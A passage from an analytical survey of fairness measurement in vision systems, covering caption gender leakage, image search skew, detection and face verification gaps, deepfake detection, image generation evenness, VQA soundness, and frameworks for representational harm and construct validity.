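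Their measure, LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), first replaces gendered words such as "woman" with a neutral marker. A text encoder turns the rest of the sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns to guess the person's gender from that list. If the classifier is confident that someone "in a white dress holding an umbrella" is a woman, the caption reveals her gender without naming it. Each correct guess scores the classifier's confidence, and each wrong guess scores zero. Then

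LIC = average score on the model's captions − average score on people's captions

Suppose the classifier guesses right on three of four captions from a model, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average score is 2.4/4 = 0.60. It also gets three right on people's captions of the same pictures, but with confidences of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so the average is 0.50. LIC is the difference, 0.10, or 10 points. If captions contained no clues, the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, and would average 0.25.

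People also use more varied words than captioning models do, which gives the classifier more clues in human-written captions. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers replace every word the model never uses with an "unknown word" marker.

Hirota and colleagues tested nine models on COCO and found that all of them amplified gender bias. Equalizer, which Hendricks and colleagues had trained to base gendered words on the person in the image, amplified it most. Compared with the same model without that training, Equalizer made fewer gender mistakes (7.7% instead of 12.9%), but its LIC was higher (11.8 instead of 7.2) because it used more stereotyped words around "man" and "woman". Checking only the gendered words would have shown an improvement.

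These figures come from an encoder that the researchers trained from scratch. They also tried BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text, both with and without further training on the captions:

| Captioning model | LIC, encoder trained from scratch | LIC, BERT with further training | LIC, BERT unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 3.7 | −0.8 | 1.9 |
| OSCAR | 9.2 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
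| Equalizer without its special training | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Equalizer | 11.8 | 7.3 | 8.6 |

NIC has the lowest score and Equalizer the highest with every encoder, which Hirota and colleagues take as evidence that LIC is robust. This supports using LIC to rank models, but not the claim that NIC amplifies bias, because NIC's score is slightly below zero with one encoder. The further-trained BERT found more clues in both sets of captions, but the score rose more on people's captions (from 39.5 to 48.0) than on NIC's (from 43.2 to 47.2). The baseline therefore depends on how well the encoder finds clues.

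The researchers hid parts of the images and had OSCAR caption them again to see where the clues came from. Its score was 48.5 on the original images, 46.2 without the object most strongly linked to gender, 39.7 without the person and 39.0 without either. Since a caption with no clues would score 25, they conclude that the language half of the model produces much of the bias. But some of the remaining clues may have come from the images, because a baseball field suggests a man even when nobody is on it.

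LIC can't show whether a woman in the image led a model to write "knife" or a knife led it to write "woman". *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* proposes DBAC, a measure that separates these two effects. It measures the effect of objects on gender by hiding the names of objects in each caption and testing how well an attacker can recover them from the rest, including the gendered words. It measures the effect of gender on objects by hiding the gendered words and testing how well the attacker can predict the gender, then adjusting for how common each object and gender is. The final score, like DPA, is (M − H)/(M + H), where M is the result for the model's captions and H is the result for captions written by people.

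DBAC also treats rare words differently. If a captioning model never uses "tire" or "diaper", LIC turns both "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" into "changing an unknown word", which deletes the clue. DBAC replaces each missing word with the nearest word the model does use, such as "wheel" for "tire".

By this measure, all 13 captioning models in the study weakened the effect of gender on objects, and eight strengthened the effect of objects on gender. The paper reports that DBAC varied less than LIC between encoders, by 84% among six trained from scratch and by 70% among four pretrained ones. But it examined the two groups separately, and in the full results the scores of six of the 13 models change sign between them. For LLaVA, every encoder trained from scratch gives a negative score (−0.07 to −0.13) and every pretrained one a positive score (0.06 to 0.10). The scores for two other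 models, BLIP and Att2In, have opposite signs in the main results and the appendix but are the same size, so at least one of those tables contains an error. I would trust either caption measure to compare models under one encoder, but not to decide whether a single model amplifies bias.

*BioPro* (2025) avoids encoders by counting gendered words in captions of people whose gender isn't visible, for example because they face away from the camera. COCO has 3,410 such images. A model could score perfectly by never mentioning gender, so the paper's combined measure also penalizes any change in how often the model uses gendered words when gender is clear:

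combined rate = √(rate when unclear² + change in rate when clear²)

If a model uses gendered words for 30% of the unclear images, and its rate on clear ones has fallen from 90% to 86%, the result is √(30² + 4²) = 30.3%. The score is easy to interpret, but it measures only the gendered words in a caption.

### Image search

An image search engine ranks pictures, and most people look only at the first few, so the usual fairness test compares each group's share of the top k results with a reference share.

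*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the share of women in image search results with US employment figures. Women were 11% of the people in Google's image results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives. In an experiment, seeing altered search results shifted people's estimates of how many women worked in an occupation by about 7%, which is a reason to care about the ranking even when every picture in it is relevant.

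Ali and colleagues measure the difference with skew:

skew = the largest value, over all groups, of |ln(share of results / reference share)|

For the CEO results, the logarithm is ln(11/27) = −0.90 for women and ln(89/73) = 0.20 for men, so the skew is 0.90. With an equal split as the reference, the value for women would be ln(11/50) = −1.51 and the skew would rise to 1.51.

The choice of reference can also change which results look best. Suppose someone searches the 1,000 photographs of medical staff for "doctor" and sees ten pictures. The best result would show five women if the reference is an equal split, four if it is women's share of everyone photographed (40%), and about three if it is their share of the doctors (a third).

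| Top ten results | Skew against an equal split | Skew against everyone photographed | Skew against the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 women, 5 men | 0 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 women, 6 men | 0.22 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 women, 7 men | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Each row does best under a different reference. Ali and colleagues distinguish two aims, independence and diversity. Independence means that a person's group shouldn't affect whether their picture appears, so the results should resemble the collection. Diversity means that the results should show every group, whatever the collection contains. They argue that diversity matters when, for example, someone chooses pictures of scientists for a recruitment leaflet, since readers who never see anyone like themselves may conclude that science isn't for them. For diversity, they use equal shares as the reference.

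The number of men in a set of image search results is hard to interpret without knowing how many men and women the collection contains. An earlier study gave CLIP gender-neutral versions of COCO captions and found that an average of 6.4 of the top ten images showed men. Ali and colleagues object that the study didn't account for the collection's gender balance. COCO has more than twice as many men as women, so 6.4 out of ten doesn't by itself show that CLIP favours men.

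Small values of k also cause problems. An unbiased system drawing ten pictures from equal numbers of men and women would still produce a split of 8 to 2 or worse about 11% of the time, so an auditor needs many queries to get a reliable average. If no women appeared, the skew would be infinite.

The simplest remedy that Ali and colleagues tried was to run each search twice, once with the word "female" added and once with "male", and show equal numbers of results from each. This did very well on both independence and diversity, partly because most of their test collections were roughly balanced by gender. In a collection with few women, showing equal numbers would satisfy diversity but violate independence.

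### Detecting people and faces

Most studies of person detectors compare recall, the share of people in each group that the detector finds. False positives can't be divided between groups as a tagger's can, because they are boxes around things that aren't people, such as lamp posts.

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested whether detectors like those used in self-driving research work equally well for pedestrians with different skin tones. Annotators sorted pedestrians in driving scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area into Fitzpatrick skin types 1 to 3 and 4 to 6. They disagreed so much about small figures that the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, so the results apply only to pedestrians near the car.

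Average precision rises when a detector finds people and falls when it draws false boxes. It was consistently 4% to 10% higher for lighter-skinned pedestrians, and neither the time of day nor how much of the person was hidden explained the gap. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians, which may be one cause.

The main test set had only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians and 387 lighter-skinned ones. Wilson and colleagues warn that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. Their formula is very cautious, but with 100 people, even a simple detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. They believe the result because it recurred across models, training settings and the larger training set. This makes it unlikely that the result came from chance in training,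 but it does less to rule out chance in the selection of photographs, because all the models were tested on the same ones.

Later studies disagree about how skin tone affects detection. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that overall they performed about equally well on light and dark skin. The clearest bias was against children, and differences between men and women appeared at night. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, the detector did better on lighter-skinned people in well-lit scenes, but not significantly better in dim ones. After the researchers filtered the skin tone labels, it did better on darker skin by most measures. The same detectors also show opposite skin tone gaps on Sony's FHIBE and Meta's FACET datasets. These results are too inconsistent to support one general figure for how much worse detectors perform on dark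 skin, so it is better to test each detector on the kinds of scenes where it will be used.

Recent results for *faces* point more consistently in one direction. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled the perceived ethnicity and sex of every face in 16,256 images from a standard face detection benchmark. They removed very blurred, hidden or tiny faces, and gave each group test images of similar difficulty. They then trained the detector YOLOv5 several times, leaving one ethnic group out of the training images each time:

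| Group left out of training | Asian faces found | Black faces found | Indian faces found | White faces found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

Recall was lowest for Black faces in every row. Leaving them out of training lowered the detector's recall on them by 2 to 3 points, but a shortage of training examples can't be the whole explanation, because a detector that had never seen a face labelled Asian still found 92.0% of Asian faces, compared with 85.7% of Black ones. One person assigned all the labels, and Moussi and colleagues ask others to treat them with caution.

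Their experiment with sex is another case where a gap shrank mainly because the detector got worse, this time at finding women. Trained on both sexes, it found 76.0% of female faces and 73.0% of male ones. Trained without women, it found 74.5% and 73.1%, which cut the gap from 3.0 percentage points to 1.4.

### Face verification and deepfakes

Face verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone compares its owner's stored picture with a new one of whoever is holding it. The system calculates a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. The same performance tests apply with little change, except that each test case is a pair of pictures. A false match occurs when the system accepts pictures of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two pictures of the same person.

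Raising the similarity threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a company needs to report both rates. If similarity scores between different people are higher in one group, the same threshold will produce more false matches in that group.

The two errors harm different people. A false non-match stops the person in front of the camera from unlocking their phone or passing through a border gate, though they can usually try again. A false match lets a stranger into someone else's phone, and the owner may not know. When police search a database for a suspect, a false match can make them suspect someone who had no part in the search.

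The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In one set of comparisons, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. Women had more false matches than men. These figures are for 2019 algorithms, and many developers have replaced theirs since.

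A large ratio between two groups' false match rates is easy to miss when both rates are tiny, but it can matter in a search. Suppose a database contains 10,000 people from each group, and false matches occur only within a group. If the rate is one in a million for the first group, a search for a member of that group who isn't in the database has about a 1% chance of matching an innocent person. If the rate is one in 10,000 for the second group, the chance for one of its members is 63%. Both rates might be acceptable for unlocking a phone.

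The choice of pairs also affects the result. Two people picked at random will often differ in sex, age and ancestry, which makes them easy to tell apart. To measure how well the system separates similar-looking people, an auditor has to compare people within the same group.

Deepfake detection uses the same kind of error rates, with "fake" as the tag. *Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 26,676 real and generated videos of people talking, balanced across 48 combinations of race, gender and age. It then trained detectors on balanced and unbalanced sets of the same size. For a detector called TALL, balanced training cut the largest gap in error rates between groups from 22.2 to 11.1 points. With wrong flags limited to 0.1% of real videos, it also raised the share of fakes that TALL caught from 68% to 90%.

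Two features of the benchmark weaken this result. The test set has only about six real videos for each of the 48 groups, so one mistake can greatly change a group's error rate. The real and fake videos also show different people. When Wu and colleagues used real and fake videos of the same people, all four detectors they had trained fell to about chance level. The detectors may have learned to tell the two sets of faces apart. If so, the fairness figures reflect that ability more than the ability to spot a fake.

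### Image generation

The prompt "a photo of a person" has no correct gender, so a test of an image generator has no ground truth. The auditor generates many images, uses a classifier to assign the people in them to groups, and compares each group's share with a target. This is a distribution test in which the auditor supplies both the group labels and the target.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, chose equal shares as the target, for two genders, three age bands and five racial categories. They measure how evenly images are spread with normalized entropy:

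evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln C

Here each p is a group's share and C is the number of groups. Equal shares give 1, and a generator that draws only one group gives 0. A split of 80% men and 20% women gives 0.72, and so does the reverse, so the measure doesn't show which group the generator draws more often.

For each prompt, HoloFair multiplies the evenness scores for gender, age and race and takes the cube root, so that a good score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. It scores both neutral prompts and prompts with nine loaded words, including "aggressive", "poor", "professional" and "trustworthy". To get the final score, it multiplies the neutral score by the 10th percentile of the loaded-word scores, which is close to the worst result, and takes the square root.

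| Generator | Neutral prompts | Near-worst loaded prompt | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| SD3.5-Large | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Flux1-dev | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Bagel | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Blip3-o | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

SDXL was the most even of the eight generators on neutral prompts and the second worst on loaded ones. It would have ranked first in an audit that used only the prompt "a person". This seems to me the most useful finding in the study, because people usually ask image generators for something more specific than a person.

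The scores depend on a classifier that Chen and colleagues built. On 518 generated images, it classified gender correctly 97.9% of the time, age 95.4%, race 92.3%, and all three 89.7%. Small errors affect the scores most when a generator's output is very uneven. If a generator produced only men and the classifier labelled 2.1% of them as women, the evenness for gender would be 0.15 instead of 0. The classifier's training images included about 20,000 portraits from eight image generators, so the classifier may be less accurate on a generator with a different style.

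Chen and colleagues used the same classifier to try to fix the problem. They trained SD3.5-Medium with rewards for output that the classifier scored as balanced, and the model's final score rose from 0.52 to 0.68. They argue that the model wasn't merely exploiting the reward, because its fairness score rose too. But both scores come from that classifier, so an independent check would need human raters or a separate classifier.

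The target of equal shares is harder to defend than the arithmetic. It requires a third of the people to be elderly and a fifth to belong to a racial category called "Others", which matches no country's population. A generator that reproduced the population of Japan or Nigeria would score badly on race. Equal shares make more sense as a check that "trustworthy" and "poor" don't produce different kinds of people, but comparing the prompts directly would do this without a target.

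### Visual question answering

A model that answers questions about pictures can be unfair by giving different answers about different groups or by answering a question that no picture could settle. Khazaie and colleagues designed FairLens to distinguish the two. Some of its 38 multiple-choice questions contain the answer, for example by stating that a candidate is qualified and asking whether to invite them to an interview. Others ask whether the person in the picture is a criminal or in pain, and the right answer is "cannot tell". Soundness is the share of answers that are right by this standard.

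This restores a ground truth of a kind, because the researchers can decide what the evidence supports without knowing anything about the person.

| Model | Sound answers | Role or status guessed when the picture can't show it | Free-text answers flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 19.5% |
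| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 14.6% |

The last column covers 31 open questions, with answers judged by another language model. GPT-5.2 did best on these despite a middling soundness score. Its weakest area was hiring, where only 67.4% of its answers were sound. Most hiring questions state the person's qualifications, so it may have withheld an answer even when the question gave enough information. Combining questions with and without enough information in one score hides the difference between such caution and guessing.

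Soundness also penalizes answers that may do no harm. If a model answers "no" when asked whether someone is a security threat, FairLens marks the answer wrong, even though "no" isn't an accusation. The gap in adverse answers makes this distinction, since only "yes" counts as adverse.

Khazaie and colleagues recommend reporting ratios alongside gaps. In healthcare, InternVL3 gave adverse answers about 0.9% of the time for Black people and 0.1% for Asian people, a gap of 0.8 points but a ratio of nine to one. Llama-3.2-Vision's rates for men and women were 58.0% and 46.2%, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3. However, the test included 171 Asian people and six healthcare questions with an adverse answer, so 0.1% is about one answer out of 1,026, and a second such answer would have roughly halved the nine-to-one ratio. The researchers give no confidence intervals, which they acknowledge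 in their discussion of limitations.

### What each task adds

All these are distribution or performance measures except soundness, which is closer to an incidence test because an unsupported guess is wrong no matter who it is about. Each measure requires an assumption that the corresponding test of a tagger doesn't.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | How well a classifier guesses gender from captions without gendered words (LIC), or the same idea in two directions (DBAC) | Captions written by people | The text encoder finds clues equally well in both sets of captions. |
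| Image search | Skew in the top k results | Equal shares, the collection or the real population | The chosen reference is the right one for the purpose of the search. |
| Person and face detection | Gap in recall | Boxes drawn by people | Each group's pictures are equally hard, and false boxes can be ignored. |
| Face verification | Gaps in false matches and false non-matches | Known identities | The test pairs resemble those the system will meet, and its threshold is the one in use. |
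| Deepfake detection | Gap in error rates | Known real and fake videos | Real and fake videos differ only in being real or fake. |
| Image generation | Evenness of groups in the output | Equal shares | The classifier reads generated faces correctly, and equal shares are the right target. |
| Visual question answering | Soundness, with the gap in adverse answers | What the question and picture support | Researchers can decide in advance which questions a picture can answer. |

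## Which harm a measurement shows

The medical tagger misses a larger share of the female doctors than of the male ones, a gap of 15 points. One person might object that this repeats the stereotype that doctors are men, and another that female doctors go missing when people search for doctors. The same gap is evidence for both complaints, though they call for different remedies.

### Four harms to groups and one to individuals

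Katzman and colleagues describe four ways in which a tagger can lower the standing of a social group:

| Harm | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reifying | Treating a group as natural and fixed, with boundaries that show in people's appearance | A tagger sorts every face into "man" or "woman". |
| Stereotyping | Repeating an over-general belief about a group | A tagger applies "nurse" to female doctors. |
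| Demeaning | Implying that a group's members deserve less respect | A tagger labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume". |
| Erasing | Failing to recognize a group, or things closely tied to its identity | A tagger doesn't apply "person" to people wearing hijabs. |

A tagger that applies a flattering word such as "beautiful" to fewer pictures of one group than of others can demean that group, because the difference implies that the group deserves less esteem.

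Katzman and colleagues class a fifth problem as a harm to the individual. A tagger that labels people by gender or race, often without their knowledge, takes away their ability to say who they are. But this can also lead to all four group harms. For example, if the only options are "man" and "woman", the tagger mislabels a non-binary person and also erases non-binary people as a group. Such labels can also make people more visible to those who would attack, watch or fire them.

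### One harm, five kinds of test

Each of the five kinds of test can detect stereotyping. An incidence test might find "girly" in the tag list, and a distribution test might find that men get more tags about jobs and women more about looks. A performance test might show that the tag "doctor" is less accurate for women. A perturbation test might show that similar portraits of a male and a female chief executive get different tags. An internals test might show that a model relied on a truck in the image when it wrongly tagged a woman as "man".

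A single kind of test, measuring accuracy, can also detect all four harms. Lower accuracy for "doctor" on women suggests stereotyping, while lower accuracy for "human" on Black people is demeaning. Lower accuracy on household objects from poorer countries erases the way people there live. A perfect score on gender is a warning sign of reifying. Nobody can read everyone's gender from a photograph, so the test labels were probably based on the same assumptions as the tagger. A developer who looked only at the accuracy gap would count that score as a success.

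Katzman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers name the harm they are looking for and measure it in several ways.

### Counting harms in captions

In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) tried this with VinVL, then a leading captioning model. They used 17,360 images from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions taken from their alt text. They devised techniques for measuring all five of the harms above, including four each for stereotyping and demeaning.

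To trace where a harm arose, they compared four descriptions of each COCO image: labels from people, labels from the model's vision half, captions from people and captions from the model. For example, if the vision half correctly labels a woman's tie but the caption omits it, the omission didn't arise in the vision half.

One test for stereotyping looked for words in a model's captions that the picture didn't support, because such words may come from stereotypes. It flagged 65% of the model's captions for COCO and 79% of those for Conceptual Captions. Wang and colleagues call these figures upper bounds, and they are very loose ones. The test counted "street" as an error when people had labelled the same thing "road", because its dictionary lists a street as a kind of road.

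To find the errors most likely to involve stereotypes, the researchers calculated how strongly each word went with a group:

P(group, word) − P(group) × P(word)

In the medical example, 40% of the photographs show a man tagged "doctor", and chance would produce 33.6%, so the score is the difference, 0.064. The researchers kept words that scored above 0.005 and had a person interpret the errors. The cutoff makes that person's job manageable, but a word can be associated with a group for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

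Another test checked whether the model mentioned an object equally often for different groups, after adjusting for the size and position of the objects in the picture. Of the 500 most common kinds of object, 23 were mentioned at different rates by gender and 20 by skin tone. These totals are weak evidence, since 500 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 25 differences by chance. However, captions mentioned ties less often for women and dresses less often for men, and those two results look meaningful.

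The tests for demeaning captions gave small counts with wide ranges:

| What the researchers counted in COCO | Model's captions | People's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning words | 0 (range 0 to 977) | 58 (range 13 to 2,492) |
| Insults that depend on context, such as calling Black men "boys" or women "girls" | 27 | 178 |
| "Female" used as a noun for a woman | 0 | 33 |

The ranges are wide because words have several meanings. The main estimate uses each word's most common meaning. The lower bound counts a word only if all its meanings are on a list of demeaning terms, and the upper bound counts it if any meaning is.

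Wang and colleagues suggest that the model used fewer demeaning words because its captions are less varied than people's. Part of the difference is simply that COCO has five human captions for each image and the model wrote only one. Dividing the human total of 178 by five gives about 36, which is not far from the model's 27. A model that writes bland captions may also demean fewer people while erasing more, because a caption like "a person on a street" contains no insult but leaves out almost everything.

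The researchers also tested whether the model failed to mention people, which they regard as dehumanizing. The model omitted darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the data don't establish a difference. In Conceptual Captions, some apparent omissions were errors in the test. In one case, the software interpreted "pop" as "father" and flagged the caption for not mentioning a person.

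### Whether a number measures what it is named for

The "pop" mistake is a failure of construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is named for. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea from the social sciences to research on fairness. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as intelligence or stereotyping, and must infer from things they can observe.

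One of their examples is software that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. It predicts how much each patient's care will cost and uses this as a measure of need. But Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care, so even accurate cost predictions could be a poor measure of need. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

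Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of validity, and treat each as a matter of degree. We can apply them to the 2017 measure of bias amplification, if someone uses its score on COCO as a measure of stereotyping:

| Aspect | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Partly. The score counts a stronger link between women and ovens as a *reduction* in bias. |
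| Content validity | Does it cover stereotypes, and only stereotypes? | It averages over 66 objects, whether or not people hold stereotypes about them. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Not always. One correction nearly halved the score but hardly changed leakage. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other things? | Most of the score came from the model applying "man" too often overall. |
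| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | This would need an experiment on people who use models with high and low scores. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers believe about stereotypes? | Amplification should be larger for handbags than for carrots. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on it? | A developer could improve the score by working on objects that nobody stereotypes. |

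The score has poor discriminant validity. The evidence on convergent validity is harder to interpret, because nobody has shown that leakage measures stereotyping either. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two unvalidated measures gives false reassurance, and by the same reasoning, a disagreement between them doesn't establish which is wrong.

They also say such tests can't settle what fairness means. In their view, the dispute over COMPAS was about values, because equal error rates and equal precision express different ideas of fair treatment.

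Invalid measures also cause practical problems. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems based on language models. They often couldn't use public tests, in some cases because the tests didn't measure what they wanted to measure.

### Which errors people see as stereotypes

Content validity depends on which associations are stereotypes, and researchers have often relied on their own judgement to decide. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people in the United States whether Americans associate COCO's 80 objects with women, men or neither. Each person was asked about some of the objects.

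| Object | Associated with women | Associated with men |
|---|---|---|
| Handbag | 21 of 23 people | 0 of 23 |
| Hair dryer | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Oven | 12 of 23 | 0 of 23 |
| Truck | 0 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Tie | 0 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Knife | 1 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Fork | 1 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Keyboard | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Only 13 of the 80 objects struck more than half of the participants as stereotypically male or female, and 18 struck none of them that way. Earlier researchers had treated knives and forks as stereotypically female and keyboards as stereotypically male, but these participants didn't. This is strong evidence against treating every gender difference in COCO as a stereotype. But people who see nothing female about a fork may still recognize a stereotype if a model keeps adding forks, spoons and ovens to pictures of women.

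People who agreed that an object was stereotyped often gave different reasons. They linked women with cats because of the phrase "cat lady", because people call women "kitten", or because they thought women liked cats more than dogs. Participants also explained why a stereotype was harmful. Excluding answers that merely repeated the stereotype, 40% of their reasons were that it implies that people shouldn't do certain things, and 26% were that it implies that they should. The varied answers about cats suggest that it would help for tests to specify more than the group and the trait. *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025) proposes that they also specify who holds the stereotype and in what context.

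### Exposing people to stereotyped errors

Wang, Bai and colleagues then tested whether such errors change what people think or do. They asked 600 people to imagine searching their own photo albums and showed them a page of eight results, five correct and three wrong. Some participants saw a search for "oven" that wrongly returned women, and others saw one that wrongly returned men. A third group saw the same pictures of women under the search word "bowl". Every correct picture contained both an oven and a bowl, so the two pages with women differed only in the search word. The researchers also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

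Participants then answered questions about who uses ovens, who tends to be the homemaker, and how warm and competent women are. They also answered questions about sexist attitudes and wrote tags and captions for new pictures. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

One page of search results is very little exposure compared with years of using a photo app, so the study doesn't rule out a long-term effect. The participants also already knew the stereotype about women and ovens. The researchers point out that a study that did find an effect on beliefs used obscure occupations, such as wig-maker, about which people had few prior expectations.

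People did *feel* that the errors were harmful. In one experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 to 9. In another, 300 people rated how far errors involving a wider range of objects made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table shows how much higher they rated errors that fit a stereotype, such as a skirt wrongly detected on a woman:

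| Comparison | Women's ratings | Men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| With a neutral error, 100 people | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| With an error that reverses the stereotype, 100 people | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| With a neutral error, 300 people | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| With an error that reverses the stereotype, 300 people | +0.25 | −0.34 |

The effects are modest on a ten-point scale, but women rated stereotyped errors as worse in all four comparisons. In the larger experiment, men were more bothered by errors that reversed a stereotype. Most of this effect came from errors involving 13 things that people wear, such as lipstick. The published effects imply that men rated these errors about one point worse when the model assigned the item to a man rather than a woman. Women also rated them about 0.2 points worse on men.

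The researchers suspect that some men felt their masculinity was under threat, or that the men's ratings reflect hostility to transgender people, but the experiment didn't test either explanation. They argue that developers should give such reactions less weight. I think that's right, but it means that a survey isn't enough to decide which errors to fix. Someone also has to judge which feelings of harm deserve a remedy.

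### Where the harm lies

The experiments found hurt feelings but no change in beliefs. Whether this counts as a representational harm depends on the definition.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, argue that most definitions of representational harm focus too much on observable behaviour and should include changes in people's thoughts and feelings. In their example, a bank's software rates someone a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant has lost no money but may think less of themselves. Chien and Danks suggest adapting existing psychological questionnaires, such as one for social anxiety, to measure these changes. They admit that surveying users after every interaction would annoy them and bias the results, so developers would often have to infer inner changes from behaviour.

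A questionnaire for users of an image tagger would also miss the people in the pictures, who may never see their tags.

Corvi and colleagues use speech act theory to separate what a system does from the effects of doing it. The theory distinguishes the words someone utters, what the person does by uttering them, and the effects. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters a string of words, makes a request, and may get the salt as a result. Similarly, a tagger might produce the word "nurse" for a female doctor. Producing that tag stereotypes her, and the effects may include her annoyance and a viewer's belief that women are nurses.

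Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and the harm as their effect, which is to entrench a social hierarchy. They remove reifying from the list of acts because they see it as a consequence of the other three. They also reject Katzman and colleagues' claim that denying people the ability to identify themselves leads to stereotyping, demeaning or erasing. They see this denial as a consequence of describing people as members of groups.

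This separation is useful because it shows what evidence each claim needs. Counting tags can establish that a tagger stereotypes people, but only a study of people can establish the effect on viewers. The weak point is entrenchment, which, according to Corvi and colleagues, happens as soon as a system produces the output, before anyone's beliefs change. If so, the null result with 600 people is no evidence against entrenchment, and it's hard to think of an experiment that would be.

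Their scheme is also designed for single outputs, and they say it would need adapting for tests that compare distributions or accuracy. That matters for taggers because many stereotypes appear only across many pictures. For example, the tag "hairstyle" is unremarkable on one congresswoman's portrait but becomes a stereotype when a tagger applies it almost only to women.

### Remedies that conflict

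Even when people agree on the harms, fixing one can worsen another. The simplest way to avoid reifying gender is to remove "man" and "woman" from the tag list, but that rules out the simplest way to avoid erasing men and women as groups, which is to have a tag for each and apply it correctly.

Deleting tags for religious objects would prevent insulting mistakes in tagging those objects, but would also erase the religion from the descriptions. Filtering out whole pictures has a similar effect. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities. Filtering captions with word lists can also erase a group, because some words are insults when outsiders use them but ordinary terms within the group.

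Another conflict is that equal tagging rates can prevent stereotyping but hide the effects of race. For example, a developer could make the tags equally common for Black and white football players. If race affected what happened to the players in some of the pictures, identical tags wouldn't show it.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues mention raising the threshold for animal words when a picture also shows a person. This remedy is narrower than Google's decision to block "gorilla" altogether. It would still let people find their photographs from the zoo, but it would not remove the risk completely.

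Katzman and colleagues think the choice should depend partly on who uses the tags. A social media company might remove risky tags to avoid stereotyping or demeaning people. Most of its users can see the picture, so a missing tag matters little to them. A blind person who relies on the tags misses whatever they leave out, so developers of a tool for blind people might accept more wrong tags to erase people less often.

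That argument is good for a tag such as "menorah", but weaker for a person's gender or race. A blind user can't check the picture for mistakes, and may repeat one to the person in the photograph. Wang, Barocas and colleagues add that researchers often justify captioning research by its value to blind people, yet the captions in COCO and Conceptual Captions often don't meet the needs those users have stated. A developer who tunes a tool to match such captions could reduce its measured errors without giving blind users the descriptions they want.
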